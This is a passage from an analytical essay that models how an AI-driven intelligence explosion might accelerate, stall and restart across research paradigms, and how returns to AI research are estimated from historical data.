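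Whether a blow-up occurs depends on the whole path, so the returns at one moment aren't enough to determine it. A slow period that ends adds only a finite delay, and a fast period can end too early to produce a blow-up. For a blow-up to occur in a switching model, either one fast regime has to last until the blow-up time t*, or infinitely many regimes have to fit into a finite time.

Generation time, the length of one trip round the feedback loop, makes a blow-up much harder. Let Tₙ be the generation time of trip n, and let ΔAₙ be the capability it adds. Ord proves that capability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if

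ΣTₙ is finite, and ΣΔAₙ is infinite

The first sum has to be finite so that infinitely many trips fit into a finite time, and the second has to be infinite so that the gains have no upper bound. Larger gains per trip can't make up for an infinite total time. If Tₙ is 1/n, the trips get shorter but their total length still grows without limit, so no blow-up occurs even if each trip multiplies capability by 2^A. If Tₙ is 1/n^1.01, a blow-up occurs even if trip n adds only 1/n.

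Ord therefore distinguishes generation time from doubling time. Doubling time can shrink towards zero even if every generation takes as long as the last, provided that each generation brings a larger improvement. Growth can then be faster than any exponential, but it can't become infinite in a finite time.

He thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system can redesign the tools around a model in seconds, but he expects such gains to run out quickly if the model itself doesn't change. Better pretraining takes months. If each generation takes at least some minimum time, progress eventually becomes a fast exponential when each one improves capability by a constant proportion, or linear when each adds only a constant amount.

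A minimum generation time rules out infinite speed, but it doesn't necessarily rule out extreme speed. How much it limits the tail depends on how short the trips can get. Thirty years of progress in one year, or 240 doublings, would require a trip every 36 hours if each trip doubled software once. With four consecutive training runs a year, each would have to bring 60 doublings, which is an improvement by a factor of about a billion billion. But if each trip took one day and doubled software once, a year would bring 45 years' worth of progress.

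A new paradigm could raise or lower this limit. A method that needed far less computation to learn might shorten each generation, while one that required training new models from scratch might lengthen the first few. Once generation time is the bottleneck, a higher r or a higher ceiling speeds up progress only if researchers can also shorten generations or gain more from each one.

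## When would an intelligence explosion stall, and what would restart it?

In a switching model, an explosion stalls when one regime's possible improvements run out before the next regime begins. Progress becomes slower than when humans did the research, even though the AI workforce is larger than ever. How long the stall lasts depends on when the next regime begins, and how well progress recovers depends on how much fishing-out carries over into it. The example below gives numbers for both to illustrate the equations and is not a forecast.

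### From take-off to stall in thirteen months

The example uses Forethought's median settings for everything except the ceiling, so r starts at 1.2 and p is 0.3. The first doubling of software takes 0.375 months (about eleven days), an eighth of the three months that Forethought assumes a doubling takes before automation. The ceiling is 30 doublings away, equivalent to 3.75 years of overall progress, whereas Forethought's range starts at six years. The example therefore represents a paradigm that reaches its limit soon after AI takes over the research.

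Each doubling lowers r by 0.04, and the doubling-time rule gives this path:

| Doublings completed | Time since the start | r | Length of the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.20 | 0.38 months |
| 5 | 1.8 months | 1.00 | 0.34 months |
| 10 | 3.5 months | 0.80 | 0.37 months |
| 15 | 5.6 months | 0.60 | 0.56 months |
| 20 | 9.6 months | 0.40 | 1.5 months |
| 22 | 13.2 months | 0.32 | 3.0 months |
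| 24 | 21 months | 0.24 | 7.8 months |
| 26 | 3.6 years | 0.16 | 2.9 years |
| 28 | 15 years | 0.08 | 40 years |

Progress speeds up for five doublings, but only by about 12 percent. Most of the speed comes from the initial jump when AI takes over the research. Software passes 20 doublings in under ten months. The stall begins after 22 doublings, about 13 months into the run, when the doubling time is back to three months.

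By that point, software is about four million times better, measured in equivalent AI copies. By Forethought's conversion, this equals 2.75 years of overall progress, slightly less than the three years between GPT-2 and GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. Software would therefore have made a large advance in a year before progress almost stopped.

The last eight doublings take nearly five centuries. This is a product of the straight-line decline, because the fishing-out from each doubling, p/r, grows without limit as r approaches zero. A different schedule would give different numbers close to the ceiling. For scale, a steady pace of one doubling every three months would catch up with this run after just under seven years. (Human researchers could not really have kept up that pace, since the same ceiling would have slowed them too.)

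A more distant ceiling delays the stall. If the ceiling is 88 doublings away, which is Forethought's median, the doubling time returns to three months after about 49 doublings and 29 months. The starting value of r affects the timing less. With the ceiling at 30 doublings, every starting r between 0.4 and 3.6 leads to a stall within about 15 months. Progress slows almost at once if r is low, and software reaches the ceiling in a little over three months if r is high.

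### How long the stall would last

If new paradigms arrive at a constant rate of 0.1 a year, slightly below the 0.14 estimated from the record since 2012, the median wait is ln(2)/0.1, or about seven years. Waits vary widely, with one in twenty shorter than six months and one in twenty longer than 30 years.

Suppose instead that arrivals depend on research effort, with the rate proportional to the AI workforce to the power 0.3. After 22 doublings, the workforce is equivalent to four million times as many copies as at the start, and the arrival rate is 2^(0.3 × 22), or about 97, times higher. The median wait falls from seven years to 26 days. This calculation assumes that the rate is 0.1 a year when AI takes over the research. If 0.1 is the rate before automation, and the initial jump multiplies it by eight, the median wait falls to about three days.

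With an exponent of 1, the median wait would be under a minute. No one could test a new paradigm that quickly, so the equation is far from describing the work that a discovery requires.

Even the 26-day figure applies to only about 2 percent of runs. In the rest, the workforce on the effort clock does so much research in the first 13 months that a new paradigm arrives before the stall. It typically arrives about seven months in, while software is still doubling every three to four weeks. An observer would see some slowing and then a new regime, and would probably not call it a stall.

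The software clock gives almost the opposite result. With one new paradigm per 40 doublings, equivalent to 0.1 a year, about 58 percent of runs reach the stall, and they then have only eight doublings left in which a new paradigm could arrive. One arrives in 18 percent of stalled runs, and in only 13 percent within the first ten years, while the other 82 percent never restart.

| Clock | Runs that reach the stall | Median wait once stalled |
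|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 90% | 7 years |
| Research effort, with an exponent of 0.3 | 2% | 26 days |
| Doublings of software | 58% | none, since most runs never restart |

Whether anyone would notice a stall therefore depends more on the choice of clock than on r. Changing r moves the start of the stall by about a year at most, while changing the clock can turn a stall of weeks into a permanent one.

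Paradigms may also become harder to find if researchers discover the most accessible ones first, just as they make the easiest improvements first within a paradigm. If the next paradigm is ten times as hard to find as it would have been at the start of the run, the median wait rises from 26 days to almost nine months. If it is 97 times as hard, the extra difficulty cancels the effect of the larger workforce and the median wait is seven years again.

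The same comparison applies to later stalls. If every regime adds 22 doublings before stalling, the search for a new paradigm is 97 times faster at each stall than at the one before. Waits then get shorter only if each new paradigm is less than 97 times as hard to find as the last. The parameter r describes the same balance between a growing workforce and harder research, but for improvements instead of paradigms.

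### What a new paradigm would restart

When a new regime arrives, the pace depends on how much of the old regime's fishing-out carries over. After 22 doublings, fishing-out has halved the pace about 9.6 times, and the larger workforce has doubled it 6.6 times. Progress is therefore about eight times slower than at the start, and the doubling time has grown from eleven days to three months.

If the new regime inherits all the fishing-out, progress resumes at that three-month doubling time. If it inherits none, the full benefit of the larger workforce returns at once, and the doubling time is 0.375/97 months, or about three hours.

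The table also includes a case where the new paradigm arrives seven years into the stall, the median wait on the calendar clock. By then, software has doubled about 27 times. The new regime again has r = 1.2 and a ceiling 30 doublings away.

| Fishing-out inherited | New paradigm at the start of the stall | New paradigm seven years later |
|---|---|---|
| All | doubles in 3 months, and 20 times in 6 years | doubles in 11 years, and 20 times in almost 300 years |
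| Half | doubles in 3 days, and 20 times in 12 weeks | doubles in 13 days, and 20 times in 11 months |
| None | doubles in 3 hours, and 20 times in 3 days | doubles in 1 hour, and 20 times in 1 day |

With full inheritance, a new paradigm hardly restarts the explosion. Even if it arrives as soon as the stall begins, the pace peaks only slightly above its level before automation. Raising the new r to 3.6, the top of Forethought's range, cuts the time for the next twenty doublings from about six years to just under two. The original regime, with a much lower r, took less than ten months for its first twenty. If the paradigm arrives seven years late, the old regime's slow approach to its ceiling has reduced the pace so much that no plausible r would produce a quick recovery.

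Full inheritance is hard to defend in this case. Much of the slowdown comes from the old ceiling, and a new paradigm that raises the ceiling should remove at least that part. If r had stayed at 1.2 for all 22 doublings, fishing-out would have halved the pace 5.5 times instead of 9.6. A new paradigm that inherited only those 5.5 halvings would start with a doubling time of about five days, faster than the original explosion.

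The three-hour figure is no more believable. It leaves no time for training runs, and the time needed to train each new generation would limit progress long before software could double that quickly. The figure also assumes that four million times as many copies can work usefully with the same experimental hardware, even though each copy's share would be four million times smaller. If the model produces a doubling time of hours, some other limit must slow progress, and a modeller has to add it before using the path after a restart.

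The pace after a restart therefore varies by a factor of hundreds depending on how much of the fishing-out carries over, and there is no good estimate of that share.

### Growth spurts within one paradigm

An acceleration can also stall without any ceiling on AI as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues describe growth spurts, which could occur because AI is better at improving some parts of AI development than others. In their model, overall efficiency A depends on two algorithms with efficiencies A₁ and A₂, and AI helps researchers improve only the second.

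The condition for acceleration uses elasticities. Let ε(X, Y) be the percentage rise in X that follows from a 1 percent rise in Y, let Ȧ₂ be the improvement in the second algorithm per unit of time, and let C be AI capability. With the first algorithm held fixed, overall efficiency accelerates if

ε(Ȧ₂, A₂) + ε(Ȧ₂, C) · ε(C, A) · ε(A, A₂) + d log ε(A, A₂) / d log A₂ > 1

The first term describes how past improvements to the second algorithm affect further ones. The product represents the feedback loop in which a better second algorithm raises overall efficiency, making AI more capable and so better able to help researchers improve that algorithm again. The last term accounts for changes in how much the second algorithm affects overall efficiency. If all the elasticities were constant, this term would be zero and an acceleration would continue forever.

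One reason they may not stay constant is a bottleneck. Suppose training needs both algorithms and their compute costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Then ε(A, A₂) equals s, the second algorithm's share of the total compute used. As the second algorithm improves, s falls towards zero, and the last term in the condition, −(1 − s), falls towards −1. The feedback loop weakens because AI keeps improving an algorithm that now uses little of the compute.

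Some arbitrary numbers show how soon this can happen. Let the first term be 0.75 and the product of the two capability elasticities be 0.5. The condition becomes

0.75 + 0.5s − (1 − s) > 1

which holds only while s is above five sixths. If the neglected algorithm accounts for 1 percent of compute at first, the acceleration ends once the other has improved about twentyfold. Even a perfect second algorithm could never reduce the total cost by more than a factor of 100.

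The other cause that Cunningham and colleagues identify is a low limit on how much one algorithm can improve. A kernel, the low-level code that carries out calculations on a chip, can at best use the chip's full capacity. If it already uses 50 percent, researchers can at most double its efficiency, however much AI helps. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may still be far from their limits.

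Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where researchers can check results cheaply, such as making models cheaper to run or finding better ways to prompt them. They expect less help with new architectures, which are expensive to test. This suggests the first growth spurts could come from areas with relatively little room left for improvement. The next spurt would begin when AI became useful for the neglected algorithm. That might happen through ordinary progress, without a new paradigm, so none of the three clocks describes its timing well.

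Tadepalli finds a similar bottleneck between tasks. In his model, humans still do the research tasks that AI cannot, and a large amount of work on one task is a poor substitute for work on another. If AI can do a share a of the tasks, total research output can never exceed

L / (1 − a)^(1/(1 − σ))

where L is the output of the human researchers alone and σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. With his value of 0.61 for σ, AI that can do half the tasks raises output at most sixfold, no matter how many copies run. At 90 percent of tasks, the limit is about 370-fold. More efficient AI therefore stops helping much unless it also learns to do new tasks.

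An intelligence explosion can also stall if AI learns new tasks but becomes no more efficient, because developers then have to spread the same compute over more work. In Tadepalli's simulations, returns in efficiency are lower than returns in learning new tasks in 80 percent of draws, so a stall would more often come from a shortage of AI labour than from tasks AI can't do. But his estimates of efficiency progress vary widely between sources, and the result covers only the period in which humans still do some of the research.

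### Picking the low apples

The apple-picking model explains why progress might come in spurts even when AI can make discoveries without human help. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. Humans can reach all of them but pick slowly, while AI agents pick quickly but only up to a certain height. Let h be the share of apples within the agents' reach, x_H and x_A the spending on humans and agents, and s_H and s_A the rates at which they find apples. Then

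apples remaining = h · e^(−s_H·x_H − s_A·x_A) + (1 − h) · e^(−s_H·x_H)

The first part covers the easier discoveries, which both humans and AI agents can make, and the second covers the harder ones, which only humans can make. A developer can't change the second part by spending more on agents.

The best strategy is to spend on agents first and switch to humans once another dollar brings the same return from either. If agents are the better choice at the start, the switch comes when spending on them reaches

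(1/s_A) · ln[h(s_A − s_H) / ((1 − h)s_H)]

Suppose agents can reach half the apples and find them ten times as fast per dollar as humans. The formula gives a spending level of 0.22, in units where s_H is 1. By then the agents have picked 44 percent of all the apples. Picking that many with humans alone would have cost 0.59. But more spending on agents could pick at most another 6 percent.

When humans take over again, they remove the same percentage of the remaining apples per dollar as they did before the agents arrived. In the switching model, a new generation of agents makes the level of software jump but doesn't permanently change the rate of progress. Cunningham and Shetty compare this to punctuated equilibrium, the idea in biology that species change little for long periods and then change quickly. A stronger generation of agents starts another spurt because it can reach higher apples,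 which running the old agents again wouldn't do.

The evidence collected by spring 2026 fits this picture fairly well. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for about two days on speeding up the training of a small language model. It tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that worked together, for an improvement of roughly 11 percent. Karpathy thought the gains were real but the work was not groundbreaking.

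In a public contest to train a similar model as quickly as possible, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records. Muon, a new training method developed by humans, reduced the time by 21 percent, while two improvements from AI systems reduced it by about 1 percent each. The comparison is slightly unfair to AI because Muon came early, when there was more left to improve. Agents have done much better on some other problems. An AI system called TTT-Discover improved a kernel used in AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes, by more than 15 percent over the best human version.

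Cunningham and Shetty estimate that, as of March 2026, agents are worth between a week and a month of professional work on such problems. That number should rise with each generation of agents. The model's result that any given generation can contribute only a limited amount should hold for longer.

They also doubt that the spurts would be easy to see in overall progress, because several factors would smooth the trend. Developers release models often and keep updating the tools around them, human discoveries open up new work for agents, and AI also helps human researchers directly.

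To represent recursive self-improvement, Cunningham and Shetty let the agents' height depend on the number of apples picked so far. Each generation first picks everything it can reach. The next generation's height is

b · (apples picked − minimum)

where b is the gain in height per apple and the minimum is the number needed to build any useful agent. Without further human work, progress is self-sustaining if b · f is above 1, where f is the density of apples at the agents' current height.

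If b · f is 1.5, a gain of one unit in height leads to further gains of 1.5 and then 2.25. If the agents reach a sparser part of the tree where b · f is 0.5, the same gain leads to further gains of only 0.5 and then 0.25, and growth stops after one more unit in total. Under these equations, humans can keep picking apples above the agents' reach, and those apples make the next agents taller. If this carries the agents past the sparse part to a denser one, the acceleration can resume on the same tree.

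A paradigm may therefore still have useful improvements left during a long stall, but ones that current AI can't find. In that case, human researchers would be more valuable during the stall than at any time in the preceding explosion. They can't restart progress this way if AI is already at least as good as humans at every kind of research, as Forethought assumes. A restart also requires enough compute to run the AI agents. Tadepalli points out that Cunningham and Shetty treat AI labour as abundant, so their model cannot stall because there are too few copies of the AI.

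### When a new paradigm slows progress at first

So far, a new regime has never made progress slower when it arrives, but the economics of general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine and electricity, suggests that it could. *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* (Helpman and Trajtenberg, 1994) presents a growth model in which each new technology of this kind is of little use until people have developed enough complementary inputs, meaning other products and methods that work with it. Each cycle therefore starts with a phase in which output and productivity grow slowly or even fall while the economy invests in those inputs. Strong growth begins only in the second phase.

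Helpman and Trajtenberg see possible support for this pattern in the spread of electricity, and perhaps computers. In 1987, the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) compares electricity and computers in the United States and finds that the productivity slowdown was stronger in the computer era.

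The slump can also repeat. Helpman and Trajtenberg's follow-up paper, *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (1996), lets sectors adopt the technology one after another. Each adoption sets off a two-phase cycle, and sustained growth comes only at the end of the sequence. A new AI paradigm might spread similarly if researchers had to adapt pretraining, reinforcement learning and the tools around a model separately.

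Suppose a developer moves 90 percent of both its AI workforce and its experimental compute to a new paradigm that doesn't yet produce useful improvements. In a rough calculation using Forethought's central value of 0.6 for the "stepping on toes" exponent, work on the old paradigm would continue at 0.1^0.6, or about a quarter, of its previous pace. A doubling time of three months would become about twelve months. If only the workforce moved and the compute stayed, the pace would fall by half.

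Software wouldn't get worse during the slump, because developers could keep using the old systems until the new ones were better. They might also avoid most of the slump by moving resources to the new paradigm gradually. Developers would lose the least progress by switching during a stall and the most by switching in the middle of a fast regime, so they have a reason to put off switching until the current paradigm slows down.

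The length of the slump is harder to predict. Electrification required new factories and machines, whereas AI researchers could rewrite training code quickly. But a paradigm that ran poorly on existing chips would have to wait for new hardware, which AI labour cannot supply in a software-only model. Judged only by the pace of progress, this slump could look just like a stall, even though the paradigm that caused it might be about to speed progress up.

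## What does an estimate from a young regime tell us?

An estimate of r from the first years of a new paradigm can be wrong by a factor of two even if the data are perfect. The usual method assumes that progress has settled into a steady pace, but settling can take decades after a change of paradigm. The error can go in either direction, so forecasters can't correct for it by lowering their estimates.

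### How forecasters estimate returns

Forecasters usually divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If effort doubles once a year and efficiency doubles 1.4 times a year, the return is 1.4. Cunningham and colleagues show when this shortcut works. If g_S is the growth rate of software and g_R is the growth rate of research effort, the law of motion implies

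rate of change of log(g_S) = λ · g_R − β · g_S

The first term is how much growing effort speeds up progress, and the second is how much fishing-out slows it. On a balanced growth path, both growth rates are constant, so the two terms cancel and g_S/g_R equals λ/β. Off that path, the ratio also depends on whatever is speeding up or slowing down progress at the time.

For their calibration, Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency, staff and compute all triple each year, which gives a return of exactly 1. They consider this reasonable because past progress has been fairly steady, but they don't expect the shortcut to hold once AI greatly speeds up its own development. They list measuring returns away from the balanced path as future work.

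The ratio λ/β measures the return to all research inputs together. When compute is fixed, only labour can grow, so r is λ/β multiplied by labour's weight α. The size of this correction matters a great deal.

### The error in the first years

A simple example shows how a new regime distorts the ratio. Suppose labour is the only input and λ and β are both 0.6, so the true r is 1. Effort grows at a continuous rate of 0.7 a year, so it doubles about once a year, and software should eventually do the same. But a new paradigm has just removed some of the old fishing-out, so software progress starts at three times its long-run rate.

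Solving the equation above for g_S, adding up the growth over T years and dividing by the growth in effort gives

measured r = ln[1 + m · (e^(λ · g_R · T) − 1)] / (β · g_R · T)

where m is the starting rate of progress divided by the long-run rate. The table also covers a regime that starts at a third of its long-run rate, perhaps because researchers are still building the tools it needs. These figures illustrate the formula and are not estimates for AI.

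| Years of data | Measured r if progress starts three times too fast | Measured r if progress starts three times too slow |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 0.7 |

In both cases the estimate takes about 26 years to come within 10 percent of the true value. The pace of progress approaches its long-run rate much sooner. In the fast case it is only 9 percent above that rate after five years, but the average still includes the early burst. A forecaster who used only the fifth year of data would estimate about 1.1, but this requires knowing when the regime began, and one year of data may be too noisy to use.

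The error grows if research is harder to parallelise, because progress then takes longer to settle. If λ and β are both 0.3, the true return is still 1, but the estimate in the fast case is 2.2 after two years and 1.8 after five.

These errors matter for takeoff forecasts. In the original example, progress would continue at a constant pace even if AI took over the research. A forecaster who measured r at 1.9 and kept p at 0.6 would instead expect the pace to double about every three and a half doublings of software, rising about 50-fold over twenty doublings. A forecaster who measured r at 0.4 would make an even larger error, because φ depends on 1/r, and would expect the pace to halve about every 1.3 doublings.

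A surge in research effort can cause the same problem without any new paradigm. If the growth rate of effort suddenly doubled from 0.35 to 0.7 a year, software progress would need time to catch up. Two years later, the formula with m = 0.5 would give a measured r of 0.6, although the true value would still be 1.

Something similar may already be happening. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues cite this figure but leave it out of their calibration because nobody outside the companies knows how much of research spending goes to running these systems. If it were 5 percent, and the growth continued at the same rate, total effort would be growing at about 1.5 a year instead of 1.1. The same software progress would then imply a return of about 0.7.

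Efficiency growth, the other half of the ratio, is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that training efficiency triples each year, but they also cite a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho of tenfold a year for all of AI development. If effort still tripled each year, the higher estimate would raise the return from 1 to 2.1. The estimates probably differ partly because the lower one includes only pretraining. But companies began training models to reason step by step only in 2024, so some of the faster progress could be an early burst like the one in the example.

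The choice could reverse their main empirical conclusion. They calculate that AI progress would become self-sustaining if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. They estimate the actual figure at about 9 percent from staff reports of productivity gains, which they think are exaggerated. But the 15 percent threshold assumes a return of 1. At a return of 1.9, the threshold falls to about 8 percent, and the same evidence would suggest that a self-sustaining acceleration was already possible.

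### Correcting for a young regime

A forecaster who knows λ doesn't have to wait for progress to settle. The equation for the rate of change of g_S can be rearranged to give

λ/β = λ · g_S / (λ · g_R − rate of change of log(g_S))

with each term averaged over the period. In the fast example, the growth rate of software falls from 2.1 to 0.98 a year over the first two years and averages 1.33. Its logarithm therefore falls by 0.38 a year, and the corrected return is 0.6 × 1.33 / (0.42 + 0.38), or 1.

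Even a poor guess at λ improves the estimate. A guess of 0.3 gives a return of about 0.7, and a guess of 1 gives 1.2. Both are much closer to the true return than the uncorrected 1.9.

The harder requirement is knowing how quickly progress is speeding up or slowing down. Ho and Whitfill, who estimated returns for three subfields of AI, had only an average rate of software progress for each and had to assume it was constant. They consider the evidence for that assumption weak and suggest that progress may have accelerated with reasoning models. An average rate can't show a burst or a slow start, so it isn't enough to make this correction either.

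### What the published estimates say

The most widely used estimate comes from computer vision, where Erdil and colleagues found a return of about 1.4, meaning that training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. Ho and Whitfill later estimated returns for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured research effort from publication records and used Bayesian inference, which combines the data with prior assumptions about the parameters.

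Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues report 90 percent credible intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last, for language models, lies entirely above 1. These intervals assume that the model is right and that publications are a reasonable measure of effort, so the full uncertainty is wider.

Ho and Whitfill question both assumptions. Publications on language models leave out work in other fields that language models rely on. For example, transformers use residual connections, shortcuts that carry information past some of a network's layers, and the idea owes much to computer vision. A measure based only on AI companies has a similar problem because companies also use academic research. Ho and Whitfill suspect that academic research has grown more slowly. If so, including it would lower the measured growth of effort and raise the estimated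 return.

The problem is worst in new fields. Erdil and colleagues note that a narrow measure of effort, such as the number of people working on one kind of program, can grow much faster than a broad one because it starts from a smaller base. Suppose software efficiency doubles every eight months. If the number of specialists in a new method triples each year, the measured return is about 0.9. If the wider field that supplies their ideas doubles every two years, using that field as the measure of effort gives a return of 3. An early burst of easy improvements pushes the estimate up, but counting only the new specialists pushes it down, and the two errors may not cancel.

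A useful measure of effort should at least explain progress better than assuming that effort has no effect (λ = 0). Erdil and colleagues report that often no measure passes this test. The data then do little to constrain λ, and the estimated return depends heavily on the researcher's prior assumptions.

Progress is also hard to measure. Eth and Davidson cite an estimate that training efficiency for language models doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. If effort tripled each year, this interval alone would be consistent with returns anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5.

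### How Forethought gets from 1.4 to 1.2

Forethought starts from the computer-vision estimate of r and makes five adjustments to predict its value when AI takes over the research. The final value is close to the starting estimate only because several large adjustments nearly cancel. The two upward adjustments together multiply r by 2.9, and the three downward ones together divide it by 3.4.

| Step | r after this step | What the size of the step assumes |
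|---|---|---|
| Computer-vision estimate | 1.4 | Image recognition is a fair guide to AI research |
| Training efficiency also improves capabilities | 2.8 | More effective compute keeps improving models as it does now |
| Gains after pretraining | 4 | Fine-tuning, prompting and tools remain productive |
| Less growth in compute for experiments | 3 | Research depends on experiments about as much as it does now |
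| No larger hardware to explore | 1.7 | AI methods depend on scale as image recognition did |
| Falling returns up to 2030 | 1.2 | No new paradigm changes the decline or the ceiling |

The last step most clearly assumes that the current regime continues, because it lowers r along one straight line towards one ceiling. A paradigm that arrived before 2030 could bring a different starting r and ceiling, and we would then have no reason to subtract the same 0.5.

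The first two adjustments also depend on current methods. To convert training efficiency into equivalent AI copies, Forethought needs to know how many doublings of the number of copies would be as useful as one doubling of effective training compute. Small machine-learning experiments suggest 1.7, studies of human productivity suggest 2.5, and Forethought chooses 2. Carrying 1.7 or 2.5 through the rest of the calculation gives a final r of 1.0 or 1.5, respectively. A new paradigm could have a different conversion rate, and today's gains from fine-tuning or prompting might not carry over to it.

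The hardware adjustment could be too pessimistic for a new paradigm. It lowers r because larger computers won't be available in any paradigm if compute is fixed. Forethought estimates the size of the adjustment from two measurements of progress in image recognition. Efficiency doubled every 16 months when measured at a fixed level of performance and every 9 months in the other measurement, so r is multiplied by 9/16. But a new paradigm might not have been explored at the current hardware scale, so it could offer many easy improvements without larger computers.

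The adjustment for experimental compute is the most disputed. Forethought lowers r by only a quarter, arguing that the most important experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs and that growth in compute hasn't allowed more of them. But its model gives labour and compute equal weight, so if compute had grown as fast as labour, removing compute's growth would halve r, and the chain of adjustments would end at about 0.8.

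Ho and Whitfill make a larger cut because they estimate that compute has two thirds of the weight in AI research and labour has one third. With compute fixed, this divides all their estimates by three, which puts them all below 1. Dividing by three in Forethought's calculation gives a final r of about 0.5. So whether progress accelerates can depend on compute's weight, even if the current paradigm continues and everyone accepts the original 1.4.

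Forethought also tries to avoid the uncertain conversion into capabilities by counting only improvements in the cost of running AI. It estimates r at between 1 and 2 this way, and concludes that r could still fairly easily be above 1. But it lists only two adjustments for this check, and neither is one of the three downward steps in the main chain. Applying those three would reduce the result to between 0.3 and 0.6, so the check supports an acceleration less strongly than it first appears to.

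To allow for error, Forethought sets its final range from a third of the median to three times the median, or 0.4 to 3.6. That easily covers the results of the alternative calculations above, but it is still a range for a single r on a smooth path.

### The ceiling is invisible at first

Early progress is also very weak evidence of how far a paradigm can go. Early growth on an S-curve is almost the same whether the ceiling is near or far, because the ceiling has hardly begun to slow it.

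The straight-line schedule from earlier sections shows roughly how long the difference stays hidden. Suppose two regimes both start with r = 1.2 and p = 0.3, but the ceiling is 30 doublings away in one and 88 in the other. The next table shows how much slower progress is in the regime with the nearer ceiling, given the same workforce.

| Doublings completed | Improvement in software | Slower pace with the nearer ceiling |
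|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32-fold | 4% |
| 10 | about 1,000-fold | 21% |
| 20 | about a million-fold | 81% |

No existing data could detect the 4 percent difference after five doublings. The upper end of the confidence interval for language models' efficiency doubling time is nearly three times the lower end. By the time the nearer ceiling is obvious, two thirds of its possible doublings have already happened. After automation, that point could come less than a year into the takeoff, as in the earlier example of a stall.

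A researcher could still fit an S-curve to the early data and read off a ceiling, but that estimate would come mostly from the assumed shape. If returns stayed constant until just before the ceiling, the early data wouldn't show even a small slowdown.

### Why fast fields attract attention

Researchers tend to move into young fields where progress looks fast, and others are most likely to collect data and estimate returns in those same fields. Suppose every new method has a true return of 1, but half start at three times their long-run rate and the other half at a third of it. After two years, the measured returns average 1.2 across all methods. If researchers study only the methods that started fast, the average is 1.9.

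The record in AI is consistent with this kind of selection but doesn't prove it. Eth and Davidson report that the compute needed to train image-recognition systems halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. The compute needed halved every 4 to 6 months for language translation and every 25 days for the video game Dota. They warn that the translation and game estimates are rougher and cover shorter periods. The fastest rates come from the shortest records, as one would expect if early bursts attracted attention. But the tasks also differ, so some of the gap may be real.

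The successful fields may be unusual. Eth and Davidson cite a broader analysis of algorithms across computer science over several decades. On large datasets, nearly half of the types of algorithm gained almost no efficiency. About a quarter doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter doubled more than once a year. Eth and Davidson suggest using these results as an outside guide to progress after a shift to a very different type of AI.

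That guide would make a regime with almost no progress quite likely, but the analysis measures only how fast algorithms improved, not how much research went into them. An algorithm may have failed to improve because it was already close to perfect or because nobody worked on it. AI developers would also choose a new paradigm because it looked promising, so it would not be a random draw from all algorithms. The sample is better evidence against assuming that every paradigm will be like deep learning than for any particular value of r.

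### What pooled data can predict

Some datasets already include changes of paradigm, which is the best reply to all these concerns. The estimates for language models begin in 2012 and cover the switch to transformers in 2017. Erdil and colleagues' record of the chess program Stockfish includes its adoption of neural networks in 2020.

An estimate from such data may already average over several regimes. A draft of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a study of research productivity in the American economy, discusses a similar possibility. Research might become less productive within every existing type of product but not in the economy as a whole, because people keep inventing new types.

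For a long run through many paradigms, the pooled ratio is the right kind of average. Dividing all the software doublings by all the effort doublings gives

pooled r = 1 / (average of 1/r over software doublings)

as long as each regime inherits the old fishing-out. The pace after automation depends on the same average, so a forecaster who expected hundreds of small switches could use the pooled value.

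This works well only if the data cover many regimes. Suppose each regime draws its r from Forethought's range and lasts for the same number of doublings. The range within one standard deviation of the average pooled value is then about 0.9 to 1.1 with twenty regimes in the data, and 0.7 to 1.7 with two. The language-model data are closer to the two-regime case, since Gundlach and colleagues trace most of the gains to very few changes.

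Data pooled across paradigms also include the gains from switching. Suppose r is 0.6 within every paradigm and p is 0.3, so fishing-out causes 0.5 halvings of the pace of progress for each doubling of software. If a new paradigm arrives every 15 doublings and removes three of those halvings, it offsets 0.2 halvings per doubling. The pooled r is then 0.3/(0.5 − 0.2) = 1, which makes progress look sustainable.

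After automation, the pooled estimate holds only if new paradigms keep arriving as often per doubling of software as they did before. If they instead arrive at a fixed rate per calendar year, software may double dozens of times before the next one. Progress would then follow the current paradigm's r of 0.6, and over ten doublings the pace would fall to a quarter of its starting level, whereas the pooled estimate would have predicted no slowdown.

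An average also can't show which regime will be in force when AI takes over the research. If half of past doublings happened at r = 2.5 and half at r = 0.6, the pooled r is 0.97. If p is 0.3 and the first doubling takes one month, the first ten doublings would take about 6 months at r = 2.5 and 20 months at r = 0.6. Using the pooled r gives about 10 months, which is wrong for both regimes.

Statistical models that allow for jumps solve only part of this problem. Erdil and colleagues propose adding random jumps to the equation for software, so that an event like Stockfish's adoption of neural networks doesn't have to be modeled as ordinary progress. This accounts for a sudden change in the level of software, but it keeps λ and β fixed afterwards, when a new returns regime would change them.

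### What experiments could add

Ho and Whitfill conclude that further analysis of historical data will add little, and that experiments would now be more useful. They propose testing how much software progress comes from better data, and whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. They also suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they achieve, to measure how much a shortage of compute slows research.

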